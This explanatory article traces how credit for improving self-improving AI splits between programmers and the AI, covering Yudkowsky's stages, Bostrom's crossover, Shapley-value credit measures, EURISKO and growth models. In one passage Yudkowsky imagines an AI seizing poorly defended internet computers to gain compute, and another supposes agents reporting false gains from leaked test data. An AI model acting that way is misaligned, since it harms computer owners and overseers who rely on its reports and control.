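# Programmer-dominated and AI-dominated development of self-improving AI, and when one could give way to the other

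## What do programmer-dominated and AI-dominated development mean?

When an AI system helps to improve itself or build its successor, its development is programmer-dominated if most of the improvement comes from the people who engineer it, and AI-dominated if most comes from the system or from AI systems of the same line. The distinction goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky. His paper *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002, printed in 2007) set out a scale that runs from an AI no more useful than an ordinary programming tool to one that contributes more to its own development than its programmers do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the name "crossover" to the point where the AI becomes the main source of its own improvement.

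### From the seed AI to a line of models

Yudkowsky devised the scale for seed AI, which nobody had built. He defined a seed AI as an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. The programmers would first build crude versions of all its mental parts, enough for a weak general intelligence, which would then help with the rest of the construction. A weak AI can understand only small parts of any complicated system, including itself, so it would begin with simple components for which the programmers had supplied a clear measure of success, and take on larger parts as its understanding grew.

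Yudkowsky called recursive self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI", and held that the programmers had to produce a working intelligence before it could contribute anything. He still defended the account four years later in a mailing-list reply, *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes* (2006), but he would no longer write that a seed AI *is* a strongly self-improving process, only that it should be possible to construct some minds that are.

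AI in 2026 improves differently. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights, that are set by training. Engineers at a company use the current model to write training software, produce training data, run experiments and check results. This work produces a new model, which then helps with the next one. The current model does not edit its own weights the way a programmer edits code. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as AI assisting its own research and development, and uses "self" in a purely structural sense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) attributes the same idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that sufficiently capable machines could help design more capable successors. The feedback can run through an organisation of AI agents, people,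 automated tests and computers.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) in this basic sense means AI improving AI so that the result is better at making the next improvement. Companies often reserve the term for the fully automated case. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the research, the AI company Anthropic divides the path to that case into stages. Before 2023 people wrote all the code. Then chatbots helped them, and later agents began to code on their own and to delegate work to other agents. In the last stage, agents design and train their successors. The stages are defined by what the AI does unaided, not by how much of the improvement it supplies, so programmer domination could end well before the last one.

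### The work of building a frontier model

Frontier companies, which build the most capable models, do many kinds of work that contribute to improving AI. The research group Epoch AI has tried to list them in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations task by task. Its closest entry to a frontier AI researcher begins with analyzing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which is far too vague for tracking automation. Epoch AI's list has more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

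Suppose a company wants its next model to cope better with long programming tasks. Somebody has to decide that this goal deserves staff and computing power ahead of other goals. Researchers then design an experiment, choosing what to change in the training and what to compare the result with. The team builds the code, data and practice tasks, then runs the experiment. Epoch AI includes in the running phase monitoring the training, maintaining the large computer clusters, and keeping the finished service stable for users. Someone then analyzes whether the gain is real and what caused it. Finally, the team communicates the finding to colleagues, who use it to decide what to try next.

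Epoch AI also rates how far current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5. At 2, the AI speeds up parts of a task while a person leads the work. At 3, it does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, and at 5, it needs little or no human involvement. These ratings are the researchers' own estimates, which they call quite subjective. The division into phases is still useful because AI can do nearly everything in one phase and very little in another. A model that writes all the code in the build phase may be carrying out choices that people made in the deciding and designing phases.

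### Six stages, from compiler to senior partner

Yudkowsky called his stages epochs. He listed four and then described two more in the text, remarking that the field generally treated those two as taboo. He meant the stages to describe a whole AI, but they apply equally well to a single task, and the clearest examples of the later stages come from narrow tasks.

At the bottom of the scale, the AI helps about as much as an optimizing compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions and makes it run faster. A compiler cannot improve a program's design or add a function. For example, engineers who train neural networks rely on compilers that merge several arithmetic steps into one, so that the chip fetches data from memory less often. This speeds up training but doesn't otherwise change the network.

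At the next stage, the AI understands a few of its own components and improves them, but it contributes little compared with the programmers. Very occasionally, a major advance by the programmers leads to a secondary improvement by the AI. The AI's work on itself is useful at this stage only as a measure of progress and does not noticeably speed up the project. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, is a reasonable example, although Yudkowsky does not assign it a stage. It used rules of thumb that it could modify. This demonstrated something new about what a program could do to itself, but people still built the next systems by hand. Yudkowsky considered EURISKO's results significant, if perhaps mildly exaggerated, and noted that later projects made almost no use of its design.

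Development is strongly programmer-dominated when the AI does real work but people's creativity still drives nearly all the progress. The AI may do much of the labour, and its programming skill may even be critical to keeping it running. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a recent example, an open model for mathematics and search. The model's developers graded how independently AI worked in each part of the project, on a scale from 1 to 5. In operational tasks such as experimentation and deployment, the AI reached 4, meaning it planned, carried out and repeated the work within goals that people had set. In the design of the model's architecture and learning algorithms, it stood at 2 and never rose above 3, because people specified the procedures or approved the important decisions. The grades measure autonomy, not productivity, so they only indirectly support calling the project strongly programmer-dominated.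 The newsletter Turing Post describes a similar pattern in agents that train other models. These agents can propose, run and evaluate experiments, but they stay within the original plan until a person points them towards a different approach.

In weakly programmer-dominated development, the AI and the programmers make roughly the same kind of improvements, but the programmers make better ones or more of them. Post-training, which turns a raw text-predicting model into a usable assistant, was an example in the spring of 2026. PostTrainBench tests how well an AI agent can post-train small models in ten hours on a single graphics processor. AI agents scored about 25 to 28 percent and human work scored 51 percent, according to *Recursive self-improvement, explained*, a newsletter summary of an essay by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Yudkowsky allowed that development could also be at this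 stage if the AI matched any one engineer but contributed little because it ran slowly or because there were many engineers.

The next stage, rough equality between programmers and AI, can be brief. One of Anthropic's internal tasks is to speed up the code that trains a language model. The human baseline is a fourfold speed-up in four to eight hours. The same newsletter summary reports a speed-up of 2.9 times in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4, and 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic's models therefore went from slightly behind the human baseline on this task to far beyond it in less than a year. The speed-up applies to one piece of code, not to AI development as a whole.

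In the last stage, AI contributes more to improvement than people do. By August 2026 this had happened in a narrow case, post-training, according to Import AI (2026), Clark's own newsletter. Locus, a research system from the company Intology, scored 44.7 on PostTrainBench with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as its underlying model, while Opus 5 without Locus scored 34.1. With more computing power, Locus produced models that collectively beat the official post-trained version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so it outdid Alibaba's own staff at post-training. But Alibaba's researchers had designed the model and done the initial training from which Locus started. Locus also worked in a bounded loop, as one can call it, in which people fixed the goal, the test and the budget, and the AI did the rest.

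### Why the scale stands apart from three others

The scale for human-driven and AI-driven improvement is one of four in Yudkowsky's paper. The others cover the AI's understanding of its own code, how its improvements build on each other, and its overall intelligence. He held that describing a seed AI's path precisely required keeping the four scales separate.

| What the scale tracks | Lowest stage | Highest stage that Yudkowsky lists |
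|---|---|---|
| Understanding of its own code | Changes code without changing the method behind it | Connects an idea of what intelligence is with its own source code, and can invent new mental processes |
| Recursion | Applies fixed routines until they find nothing more | Some improvements make it smarter and reveal new possible improvements |
| Human-driven and AI-driven improvement | Helps no more than a compiler | Makes the same kind of improvements as people, who make better ones or more (two later stages follow in prose) |
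| Overall intelligence | A tool whose behaviour programmers specify | "Infrahuman": of the same basic character as human intelligence, but well below it |

An AI can advance on one of these scales without advancing on another. For example, an AI that understands its own code well enough to invent a new algorithm may still invent worse algorithms than its programmers do. In Yudkowsky's account, which party contributes more depends on their relative skill in the particular area and on how much effort each spends there.

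An AI's overall intelligence is an equally poor guide to whether it or its programmers dominate development. A compiler has almost no intelligence, yet programmers long ago stopped writing most machine code by hand, because a compiler works faster and never gets bored, and so can put more effort into each instruction than a person could in the same time. Yudkowsky expected AIs to have the same advantage at higher levels of design. He also proposed giving an AI a built-in sense for code, similar to human vision, and compared human programmers, who lack one, to blind painters. An AI with such a sense might surpass people at programming well before it matched their general intelligence. Conversely, an AI with human-level intelligence that ran very slowly would leave most of the work to its programmers.

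Recursion needs its own scale because a process can produce many improvements without ever getting better at improving. At the third of Yudkowsky's four stages of recursion, the AI always has plenty of small improvements to make, and usually has some left when the programmers next upgrade it. But only the programmers' upgrades are powerful enough to open up new kinds of improvement, so the process would still depend on people even if the AI made most of the changes.

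Current research draws the same line with a formula. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one round of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

where Xₖ is whatever the process modifies in round k, such as the model, its tools or its practice tasks. Φₖ is the feedback, and Iₖ is the improver, meaning the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. If the same fixed procedure serves as I in every round, X can improve for a long time while I stays as it was. Recursion in the full sense requires I to improve too, and a series of ever better agents does not establish that it has.

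In their survey, Liu and colleagues use "who drives it" to mean the source of the feedback, which may be people, the environment, an AI judge, or a feedback mechanism that itself changes with experience. This is narrower than the meaning of domination in Yudkowsky's paper. For example, a coding project that learns from automatic tests gets its feedback from the environment, whether an AI or a programmer writes the better code.

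### The crossover and three events near it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined the crossover as the point beyond which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from the work others do on it. On Yudkowsky's scale, this is where the AI moves from rough equality with its programmers into the lead. Bostrom's "others" are a broader group than Yudkowsky's programmers, because they include people outside the project whose work improves the system. When the definition is applied to a modern AI company, the "system" has to mean the line of models, because a new model took no part in the work that produced it.

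People discussing the crossover often confuse four events: the AI's contribution becomes significant, it passes half of the total, human work becomes unnecessary, and progress becomes self-sustaining. Each of the first three can happen without the next.

A contributor can be indispensable without being the main one. Compilers were already contributing significantly to software development decades ago, and it would almost stop without them. But people conceive and design the software, and compilers have never made up close to half of the total contribution.

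An AI could also supply most of the improvement and still need people. Suppose AI agents at a company propose, build and test nearly every change to the next model, and by any fair count account for 70 percent of the improvement. Twenty employees decide which results to trust. Every few weeks the agents announce a gain that came from test questions leaking into the training data, and an employee notices. Without the employees, the agents would keep building on false gains, and the models might get worse. This company has passed the crossover but still needs its staff. For this reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* asks anyone who describes such a process to specify how much people are involved and where. Counting the tasks that people still perform can also overstate how much people are needed. Epoch AI points out that AI systems may not need some of these tasks, such as writing memos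 to summarise results, if they have other ways of communicating with each other.

A process that needs no human help can still run out of improvements. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, built a small agent that repairs logic programs. Each program combines eight yes-or-no inputs through operators such as AND and OR, and the agent has to find the combination that matches a hidden target. A checker either accepts a candidate or returns an input on which it fails. An agent that learned from these failures needed 10.42 checks on average, against 1,094 for one that tried the candidates in the same order without learning from failures. Given enough time, both reached the same 2,187 targets, so better search put no new target within reach. Wider permissions did increase the number of reachable targets, from 81 when the agent could change only the bottom layer of operators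 to 2,187 when it could change every layer. The experiment involved no neural network, and the agent repaired other programs rather than itself, so it is only an analogy for self-improvement. Still, the dependence is the one Yudkowsky described, in which the AI exploits the available possibilities and somebody else has to enlarge them.

Yudkowsky calls the remaining event open-ended self-improvement. Progress is open-ended if it would continue without the programmers because the improvements the AI can see, once made, leave it capable enough to see new ones. Suppose the AI's work brings a gain of 10 units, which enables it to find another worth 5, then one worth 2.5, and so on. Its total gain would never exceed 20, even though it kept improving itself without the programmers. If every gain led to another at least as large, the total would have no such limit.

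In 2015, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy drew a related distinction between "weak" and "strong" RSI. (These labels have nothing to do with weak and strong programmer domination.) Weak RSI improves performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns. Strong RSI improves the ability to improve, which could start a feedback loop without a clear limit. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (July 2026) adopted this distinction and found no deployed system that had convincingly reached strong RSI.

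The four events need not come in the order given above. For example, a slow AI working beside a thousand engineers might supply only a tenth of the progress, yet be able to keep improving indefinitely without them because each gain would reveal the next. Its self-improvement would then be open-ended before it reached the crossover. This is possible because Yudkowsky's condition concerns what would happen if the programmers left, while Bostrom's concerns who does most of the work while they are there.

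### The five levels of 2026

*The Last AI Built by Humans* proposes a newer scheme with five levels. Duan and 34 other Chinese researchers, some of whom work at the technology company ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, posted the paper on September 10, 2026. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises the levels. At Level 1, AI carries out upgrades that people designed. At Level 2, it diagnoses its own weak spots and decides how to fix them. At Level 3, it decides what to learn next, and at Level 4, it decides how to adapt once it is in use. At Level 5, it can redesign the improvement process itself.

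The Live Science news article *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026) describes development at the lower levels as largely human-led, and at those levels the scheme resembles Yudkowsky's. An AI that only carries out upgrades devised by people is probably at the stage of strong programmer domination or below. The higher levels are less similar to Yudkowsky's stages, because the levels rank which decisions people have handed over, while his stages rank how much of the improvement comes from each side. A toy program that redesigns its own method of improvement but gains almost nothing from it would be at Level 5, yet near the bottom of Yudkowsky's stages. Level 5 is closer to the top of his recursion scale, but still differs from it, because permission to redesign the process does not ensure that the redesign makes new improvements possible.

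The researchers classified 491 existing papers, placing 75.4 percent at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9 percent, about 29 papers, at Level 5. Yet sustained gains across successive generations of models remain an open problem, as The Rundown AI notes. People can also keep a great deal of authority at the top level, where the scheme still lets them set objectives, protect the tests, control access to resources and veto releases.

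Other scales from the same year also measure autonomy. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) ranks scientific AI from 0 to 5 by how much people intervene, and notes that the levels do not by themselves measure intelligence or scientific merit. At level 3, an AI chooses and carries out experiments, but only on a question and within limits that people have defined. Such a system could make every discovery in its small domain without affecting how anyone builds AI.

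The five levels are already used to describe systems of modest scope. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on skills for robots and other embodied agents, places its own improvement loop at the first three levels and does not claim the fifth. It uses "RSI" for a loop that improves something outside the model, in this case the skills. It calls a gain self-improvement only when a control version developed alongside provides a baseline.

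## How can credit be divided between people and the AI?

Whether most of an AI's improvement comes from people or from the AI itself depends on how one measures their contributions. There are at least four possible measures, and they can give different results for the same project.

The simplest way to divide credit is by each party's share of the effort or output, such as hours worked or lines of code written. These are easy to count, but one worker can contribute as much in an hour as another does in a hundred.

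The second measure is removal loss, or how much progress would fall if one party left. It reflects the value of a party's work better than volume does, but it depends on what would replace that party. A company that could rent a rival's model the next day would lose little by giving up its own. Removal losses also add up to more than 100 percent when the parties depend on each other.

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, avoids this double counting because the shares always add up to the total. It is calculated as if the parties joined the project one at a time, with each credited for the progress it adds on joining. That amount depends on the order in which they join, so each party's share is its average credit over all possible orders.

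The last measure is the share of spending, for example the cost of running the AI compared with the researchers' salaries. A sensible company spends more on whatever brings more progress per dollar, so spending is some guide to value. But spending also depends on prices. If the AI's price halves and the company uses it as much as before, the AI's share of spending falls even though it does the same work.

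### A worked example

Suppose that people alone would make 1 unit of progress a year, the AI alone 0.1, and the two together 4. Removing the AI would cut progress by 75 percent, to 1 unit, and removing the people would cut it by 97.5 percent, to 0.1.

The Shapley value averages what each side adds across the two orders in which they could join. If the people join first, they add 1 unit and the AI then adds 3. If the AI joins first, it adds 0.1 and the people then add 3.9. The people add 2.45 units on average, so they get 61 percent of the credit even though adding the AI quadrupled progress. The AI adds 1.55 units on average and gets 39 percent.

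The general formula explains why. If P is what the people would achieve alone, A what the AI would achieve alone, and T what they achieve together, then

AI's Shapley share = (A + T − P) / 2T

The AI's Shapley share is more than one half exactly when A, the progress it could make alone, is greater than P, the progress the people could make alone. This holds however much progress, T, they make together. Under the same condition, removing the AI would reduce progress more than removing the people would. Uplift, meaning how much more people accomplish with AI than without it, is T divided by P, and no amount of uplift is enough by itself to give the AI most of the credit. For example, an AI that can do nothing alone but makes people a hundred times as productive has a Shapley share of 49.5 percent.

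Now suppose the AI gets better every year, while the people alone would still make 1 unit. The table shows such a project over four years, and year 2 is the example above. All the figures are invented, and the shares of output and spending are assumed separately from the progress figures.

| Year | AI alone | Both together | AI's share of output volume | Loss without the AI | AI's Shapley share | AI's share of spending |
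|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 60% | 33% | 17% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 4 | 80% | 75% | 39% | 17% |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 95% | 88% | 56% | 33% |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 99% | 92% | 71% | 60% |

The AI's share is above one half by volume in year 1, by removal loss in year 2, by Shapley value in year 3 and by spending in year 4. In any of these years, the company could truthfully announce that AI now accounts for most of its progress. The order in which the measures pass one half can differ from project to project. An expensive AI might take up most of the budget before it achieved much, and a very cheap one might never take up most of it. Even in year 4, when the AI has a majority by every measure, progress would fall by half if the people left.

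### EURISKO and the Traveller tournament

In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, gave a numerical estimate of how credit should be divided between himself and his program EURISKO. He had entered the program in a national tournament of a wargame called Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron in 1981. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Fighting the battles took little skill, so the better-designed fleet usually won.

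Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how he and the program divided the work. He typed in 146 concepts, such as kinds of weapon and damage, and supplied a conventional fleet of twenty large ships as a starting point. EURISKO changed the fleet, simulated battles between versions, and derived general rules from the differences between winners and losers. It then used these rules to guide further changes. After every 12 hours or so of machine time, usually in the morning, Lenat went through the results, deleted rules he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* gives the same account of the overnight runs and morning deletions.

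The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles. In a typical battle it lost about three ships in the first exchange for every one it sank, but it had almost five times as many as the enemy. It won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

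Lenat wrote that "the final crediting of the win should be about 60/40%" in his own favour, and added that neither could have won alone. He credited EURISKO with all the innovative designs and with recognising the significance of most of them. He said he had recognised the rest himself, and had caught flawed rules that EURISKO would have wasted a great deal of time on before correcting them.

None of the measures gives Lenat's 60/40 split. EURISKO ran for about 1,300 hours, so Lenat would have inspected it roughly 108 times. If each inspection took him an hour, EURISKO did 92 percent of the work by time. If neither could have won alone, the removal loss is 100 percent for both, and the Shapley value gives each of them half. Lenat's figure was a judgement about whose work mattered more. His remark about the flawed rules suggests that EURISKO would eventually have corrected them itself, so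 part of his contribution was speed, which could decide the result because the tournament had a fixed date.

He derived his split from his morning inspections, so it also seems to leave out the work of building EURISKO. He had conceived the project in 1976, and his share would be much larger if the years of programming counted too. The same problem arises at an AI company, where the people who built the first model made every later one possible and would deserve credit for everything if one looked back far enough. A useful measure has to cover a limited period, such as the work that turns the current model into the next one.

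Moreover, Lenat was dividing the credit for a fleet, and EURISKO contributed less to improving itself. For elementary mathematics, he and two colleagues had condensed an earlier program's rules of thumb into fifty. After running for about 500 hours, EURISKO had added 11 valuable ones, or 18 percent of the combined total. Lenat regretted that none of its discoveries was a powerful new rule specific to the mathematics it was studying. He had also designed EURISKO to be able to modify the code that controlled it, but its attempts always produced bugs.

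### Four hard cases

An optimizing compiler produces practically all the machine code in a modern program, so it gets nearly all the credit by volume. Its share of spending is close to zero. Its removal loss is very large, but it can do nothing without a programmer, so its Shapley share stays below one half. Of these four measures, only spending and the Shapley value fit the usual view that people develop the software.

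A compiler can also optimize its own code. Yudkowsky discusses this case in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. He points out that the compiler gets a single speed boost, of perhaps 50 percent, and then never improves itself again. The compiler might account for all the progress on the day of the boost, but over a year the boost would be one item among many that the programmers had worked on.

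Volume is also misleading when an AI writes most of the code for people's ideas. Suppose coding used to fill half of the researchers' time and now takes almost none, because an AI does it. The researchers can test about twice as many ideas, so progress doubles. If the AI would achieve nothing without their ideas, its removal loss is 50 percent and its Shapley share is 25 percent, even if it writes 99 percent of the code. Having the ideas doesn't guarantee most of the credit either. EURISKO came up with all the innovative ideas, but Lenat still gave himself the larger share of the credit because he picked out the good rules and removed the bad ones.

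When an AI runs as many slow copies of one model, one has to decide whether the copies count as one party or many before calculating credit. Suppose that a project needs its human staff and at least one of 999 copies. If the copies count as one party, the staff and the AI each get a Shapley share of one half. If each copy counts separately, there are 1,000 parties, and the staff get 99.9 percent because they make the project possible whenever they don't join first. If the project instead needs all 999 copies, still counted separately, every party gets an equal share, so the copies together get 99.9 percent. The crossover concerns whether the system as a whole drives its own improvement, which is a reason to count all the copies as one party and all the staff as another.

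Adding up the copies' hours would not be enough to divide the credit. Yudkowsky remarks in the debate that ten thousand researchers could not do in one year what a hundred could do in a hundred years. Both groups put in 10,000 years of work, but the smaller one can build on its own results for a century. A thousand copies that each work at a hundredth of a researcher's speed do as much total work as ten researchers, but they take a hundred times as long to complete any series of steps in which each depends on the last.

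Gains that come only from more computing power are the hardest to assign. Suppose a company trains the same design on ten times as many chips and gets a better model. Neither the programmers nor the AI had a new idea. If credit depends on the system's "own actions", in Bostrom's phrase, it goes to whoever obtained the chips, which in this case was the staff. Yudkowsky imagines the opposite case, in which an AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to make its planned changes. It takes over poorly defended computers on the internet and continues there. At first it is no more skilled at improving itself than before, but it has far more computing power. The AI obtained the machines, so their effect counts as self-improvement.

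More computing power can also distort the share of spending. Some of a company's chips run the AI that does research, while others train the next model. Only spending on the first group is comparable to researchers' salaries. If spending on both groups counted as AI labour, any company that spent more on training than on its staff would appear AI-dominated, even if its AI did no research.

### Hanson's objection: the rest of the economy

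The chips came from another company, whose engineers are neither the AI's programmers nor part of the AI. Much else that improves an AI also comes from outside the company that builds it. In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) argued that futurists greatly overestimate how independent future technologies will be of the rest of the world. People became rich through a worldwide division of labour, in which innovations in each place depend on advances everywhere else. For example, designing smaller chips keeps getting harder, but a richer world can spend more on it. A small group could race ahead alone only if its technology depended solely on its own advances, and Hanson thought no such technology had yet appeared.

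In the debate, Hanson used the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as a test case. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team developed the mouse and a working hypertext system and demonstrated them in 1968. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its tools never made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He expected the same of AI. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content that developers share, the whole industry could grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead.

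Hanson's argument against the idea that a single project could take over the world also affects how to divide credit. Suppose a company's AI improves by 10 units in a year. Better chips, published research and other outside work account for 6 units, the company's own AI for 3, and its staff for 1. (In practice these contributions would depend on each other, and separating them would require something like the Shapley value.) The AI has contributed three times as much as its programmers, which puts it well past equality on Yudkowsky's scale. But it has supplied only 30 percent of the total, so the crossover has not happened by Bostrom's definition, which compares the system with everyone else who works on it.

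One reply is that depending on something is different from being improved by it. The company could not work without electricity, but an unchanged supply does not explain why this year's model is better than last year's. Only changes in what the company gets from outside should count. This weakens Hanson's objection but does not answer it, because chips and published research do improve from year to year.

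Yudkowsky replied that an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms would be a new kind of feedback. Throughout economic history, people had improved their tools and knowledge while their brains stayed much the same, but an AI could change the algorithms it uses to make improvements. He thought that Engelbart's tools had failed to take off because too little of what they produced went back into making better tools. Hanson answered that almost any development can be described as either completely new or another example of something familiar, so the question was which description was more useful. The debate took place in 2008, so neither could test his view on an AI that did much of its developers' work.

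Yudkowsky also argued, more importantly for the crossover, that it is much easier to show that AIs will not race ahead of each other than that AIs as a group will not race ahead of people. The division of labour that Hanson described could also exist among AIs. If the chip designers and outside researchers in the example use AI too, some of the 6 outside units would be the work of AI systems elsewhere.

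### Drexler's objection: no single self

The engineer Eric Drexler doubted that there would be a single self-improving system to receive the credit. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes AI research as a set of loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, creating benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of these tasks requires an AI that can do everything. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate each of these, and AI technology will then improve AI technology without any single system improving itself. Even upgrading one product need not involve self-modification, because a separate development service can collect data from many copies of the product, use it to build a better version, and test that version before release.

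Drexler's later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* applies this view to existing tools. Training a neural network requires calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and researchers once derived the formulas by hand for every family of models. Then programs such as Theano automated the work, which opened the field to many more people. Theano contained no AI in the modern sense, but it helped researchers build better AI, which now helps them build better tools. Drexler calls this feedback "human-mediated" because people pass the improvements from one tool to the next.

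Contributions can be added up even without a single self. A car factory has no self either, but one can still ask whether its machines or its workers do more of the work. This requires only a boundary and a rule about what counts as AI. The essay also acknowledges that language models now take on broad, human-like roles, including writing code, using tools, reviewing results and helping to train other models. If one company's model does all of these jobs, its contributions are easier to add up than those of a thousand separate tools.

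Drexler's account makes the choice of measure more important. He expected people to move from technical work to describing tasks and evaluating results, while progress per hour of human effort rose without any obvious limit. People would soon contribute almost nothing by volume. But if the AI could achieve nothing without their descriptions and evaluations, its Shapley share would never reach one half. However, he also thought that basic AI research needs very little human intervention. If so, the AI could make a lot of progress alone and might have most of the credit by Shapley value too, even if people still guided how it was used.

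### The crossover for a company and for the whole field

For a company, the crossover still makes sense as a comparison between its line of models and its staff. It has happened if, given the same chips, published research and other outside help, the models would make more progress without the staff than the staff would without the models. This is the condition A > P from the worked example. Meeting it shows that the models are ahead of the staff, but not that they have also outdone the outside world, as Bostrom's definition requires.

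A company's line of models can also improve through the work of another company's AI. The research system Locus, running on Anthropic's Claude, post-trained Alibaba's small Qwen model better than Alibaba had. The improvement came from outside Alibaba's line, but for the field as a whole it was a case of AI improving AI.

If credit is divided across the whole field, the two parties are all the AI systems and all the people who work on improving AI. This includes chip designers and academic researchers, so much of Hanson's objection no longer applies. Drexler's objection matters less too, because nobody has to identify a particular system that improves itself. The result can differ greatly from the result for a single company. In the example of 10 units, suppose AI systems elsewhere did 5 of the 6 outside units. The company's own AI supplied only 30 percent of its improvement, but AI of all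 kinds supplied 80 percent. If every company were in this position, the field would have passed the crossover even though no company's AI had done so by itself.

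## What makes the balance shift from people to the AI?

At the start of a project, people do all the work because no AI exists yet to help. The balance shifts only if the AI's contribution grows faster than theirs. Yudkowsky traced this growth through the AI's components, one improvement at a time. Bostrom treated it as growth in total effort, which makes it possible to calculate when the crossover would come under given assumptions.

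### How one improvement leads to another

Yudkowsky's account starts with a single component. Suppose the programmers of a seed AI wrote the routine it uses to search its memory, and the AI rewrites that routine to work better. Yudkowsky uses the term self-encapsulation for this change, which makes the AI a partial cause of the component. If the AI later becomes smarter for any reason, it can improve the routine again. For example, the programmers might upgrade the AI's reasoning, and the AI could then improve its memory search without their working on it. This secondary improvement may or may not make the AI smart enough for a tertiary round.

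Secondary improvements stay small while the AI has taken over only a few components. Yudkowsky gives no figures, but an AI that can improve 5 of its 100 equally important components illustrates the effect. The programmers make the whole AI 10 percent better, and the AI then makes its 5 components 10 percent better, which adds 0.5 percent overall. The next round adds only 0.025 percent, for a total of about 10.5 percent. If the AI can improve 50 components, its rounds add 5 percent, 2.5 percent, 1.25 percent and so on, and the total approaches 20 percent, half of it from the AI.

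If the AI covers a fraction c of its components, a gain of g by the programmers grows to g/(1 − c), and the AI contributes a fraction c of that total. This assumes that an AI that is 10 percent better can improve its components by 10 percent. If it could improve them by only 5 percent, its contribution would at most equal the programmers', even if it covered every component.

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on the speed of AI progress, gives a similar example about an ordinary company, Google. If Google let people find things 10 percent faster, and its own employees spent about 0.5 percent of their working time on searches, they would save 0.05 percent of their time, and the next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. If Google's products instead helped with everything its employees did, and all became 10 percent better at once, the employees might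 be almost 10 percent more productive. The guide counts this as the crossover. By Shapley value it would not be the crossover, because the products could do nothing without the employees.

Yudkowsky also expected people to dominate early development because a seed AI starts with very little intelligence to apply to itself. Human culture grew exponentially because each piece of knowledge makes it easier to acquire more, but human brains were powerful from the beginning. A seed AI's are not, so its early progress need not be exponential. He also thought an AI would need more intelligence to improve its basic mental talents than to add to its expertise, and more still to improve the underlying computational machinery. It would therefore improve the shallow components first and leave the deep ones to the programmers.

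For a line of language models, the components are the parts of the process that produces the next model, such as training code, practice tasks and tests. Once a model can write the training code, a better model can write better training code. This is how Anthropic's models overtook the human baseline on the company's training-code task. If people still decide by themselves which experiment to run, better models do not improve that decision in the same way.

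### Effort and resistance

Bostrom summarised the speed of an AI's improvement in one relation:

Rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, weighted by the skill behind it, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to being improved. Benthall (2015) points out in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that Bostrom gave no units for any of these quantities. The relation can therefore show how the balance might shift, but not when.

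The effort comes partly from people and partly from the AI. In the simplest case, people contribute a constant amount H, and the AI contributes in proportion to its own capability I:

dI/dt = (H + aI) / R

Here dI/dt is the rate at which capability grows, a is the amount of effort that each unit of capability adds, and R is recalcitrance, which is constant. The AI's effort equals the people's when aI = H, so the crossover comes when capability reaches H/a. If capability starts at zero, the solution is

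I = (H/a)(e^(at/R) − 1)

and the AI's share of the effort after time t is

aI / (H + aI) = 1 − e^(−at/R)

This share reaches one half at t = R·ln2/a, or about 0.69R/a. The table shows the result for H = R = 1 and a = 0.1 per year, so people alone would add one unit of capability per year.

| Years from the start | Capability | AI's share of the effort | Rate of progress (1 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
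| 1 | 1.1 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 39% | 1.6 |
| 6.9 | 10 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 17.2 | 63% | 2.7 |
| 20 | 63.9 | 86% | 7.4 |

The crossover comes after 6.9 years, when total progress is twice as fast as at the start. The AI's share rises most quickly at the beginning. Progress speeds up by 10.5 percent a year both before and after the crossover, so a company that tracked only its rate of progress could not tell when it had passed that point.

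The number of people doesn't affect when the balance shifts. If H were 2 instead of 1, the AI would need twice the capability to match them, but they would also build it twice as fast.

Several assumptions make the transition this smooth. Recalcitrance and people's effort both stay constant. The AI contributes in proportion to its capability from the start, with no minimum level below which it is useless. Every gain takes effect immediately, and the AI's effort can replace people's effort in any part of the work.

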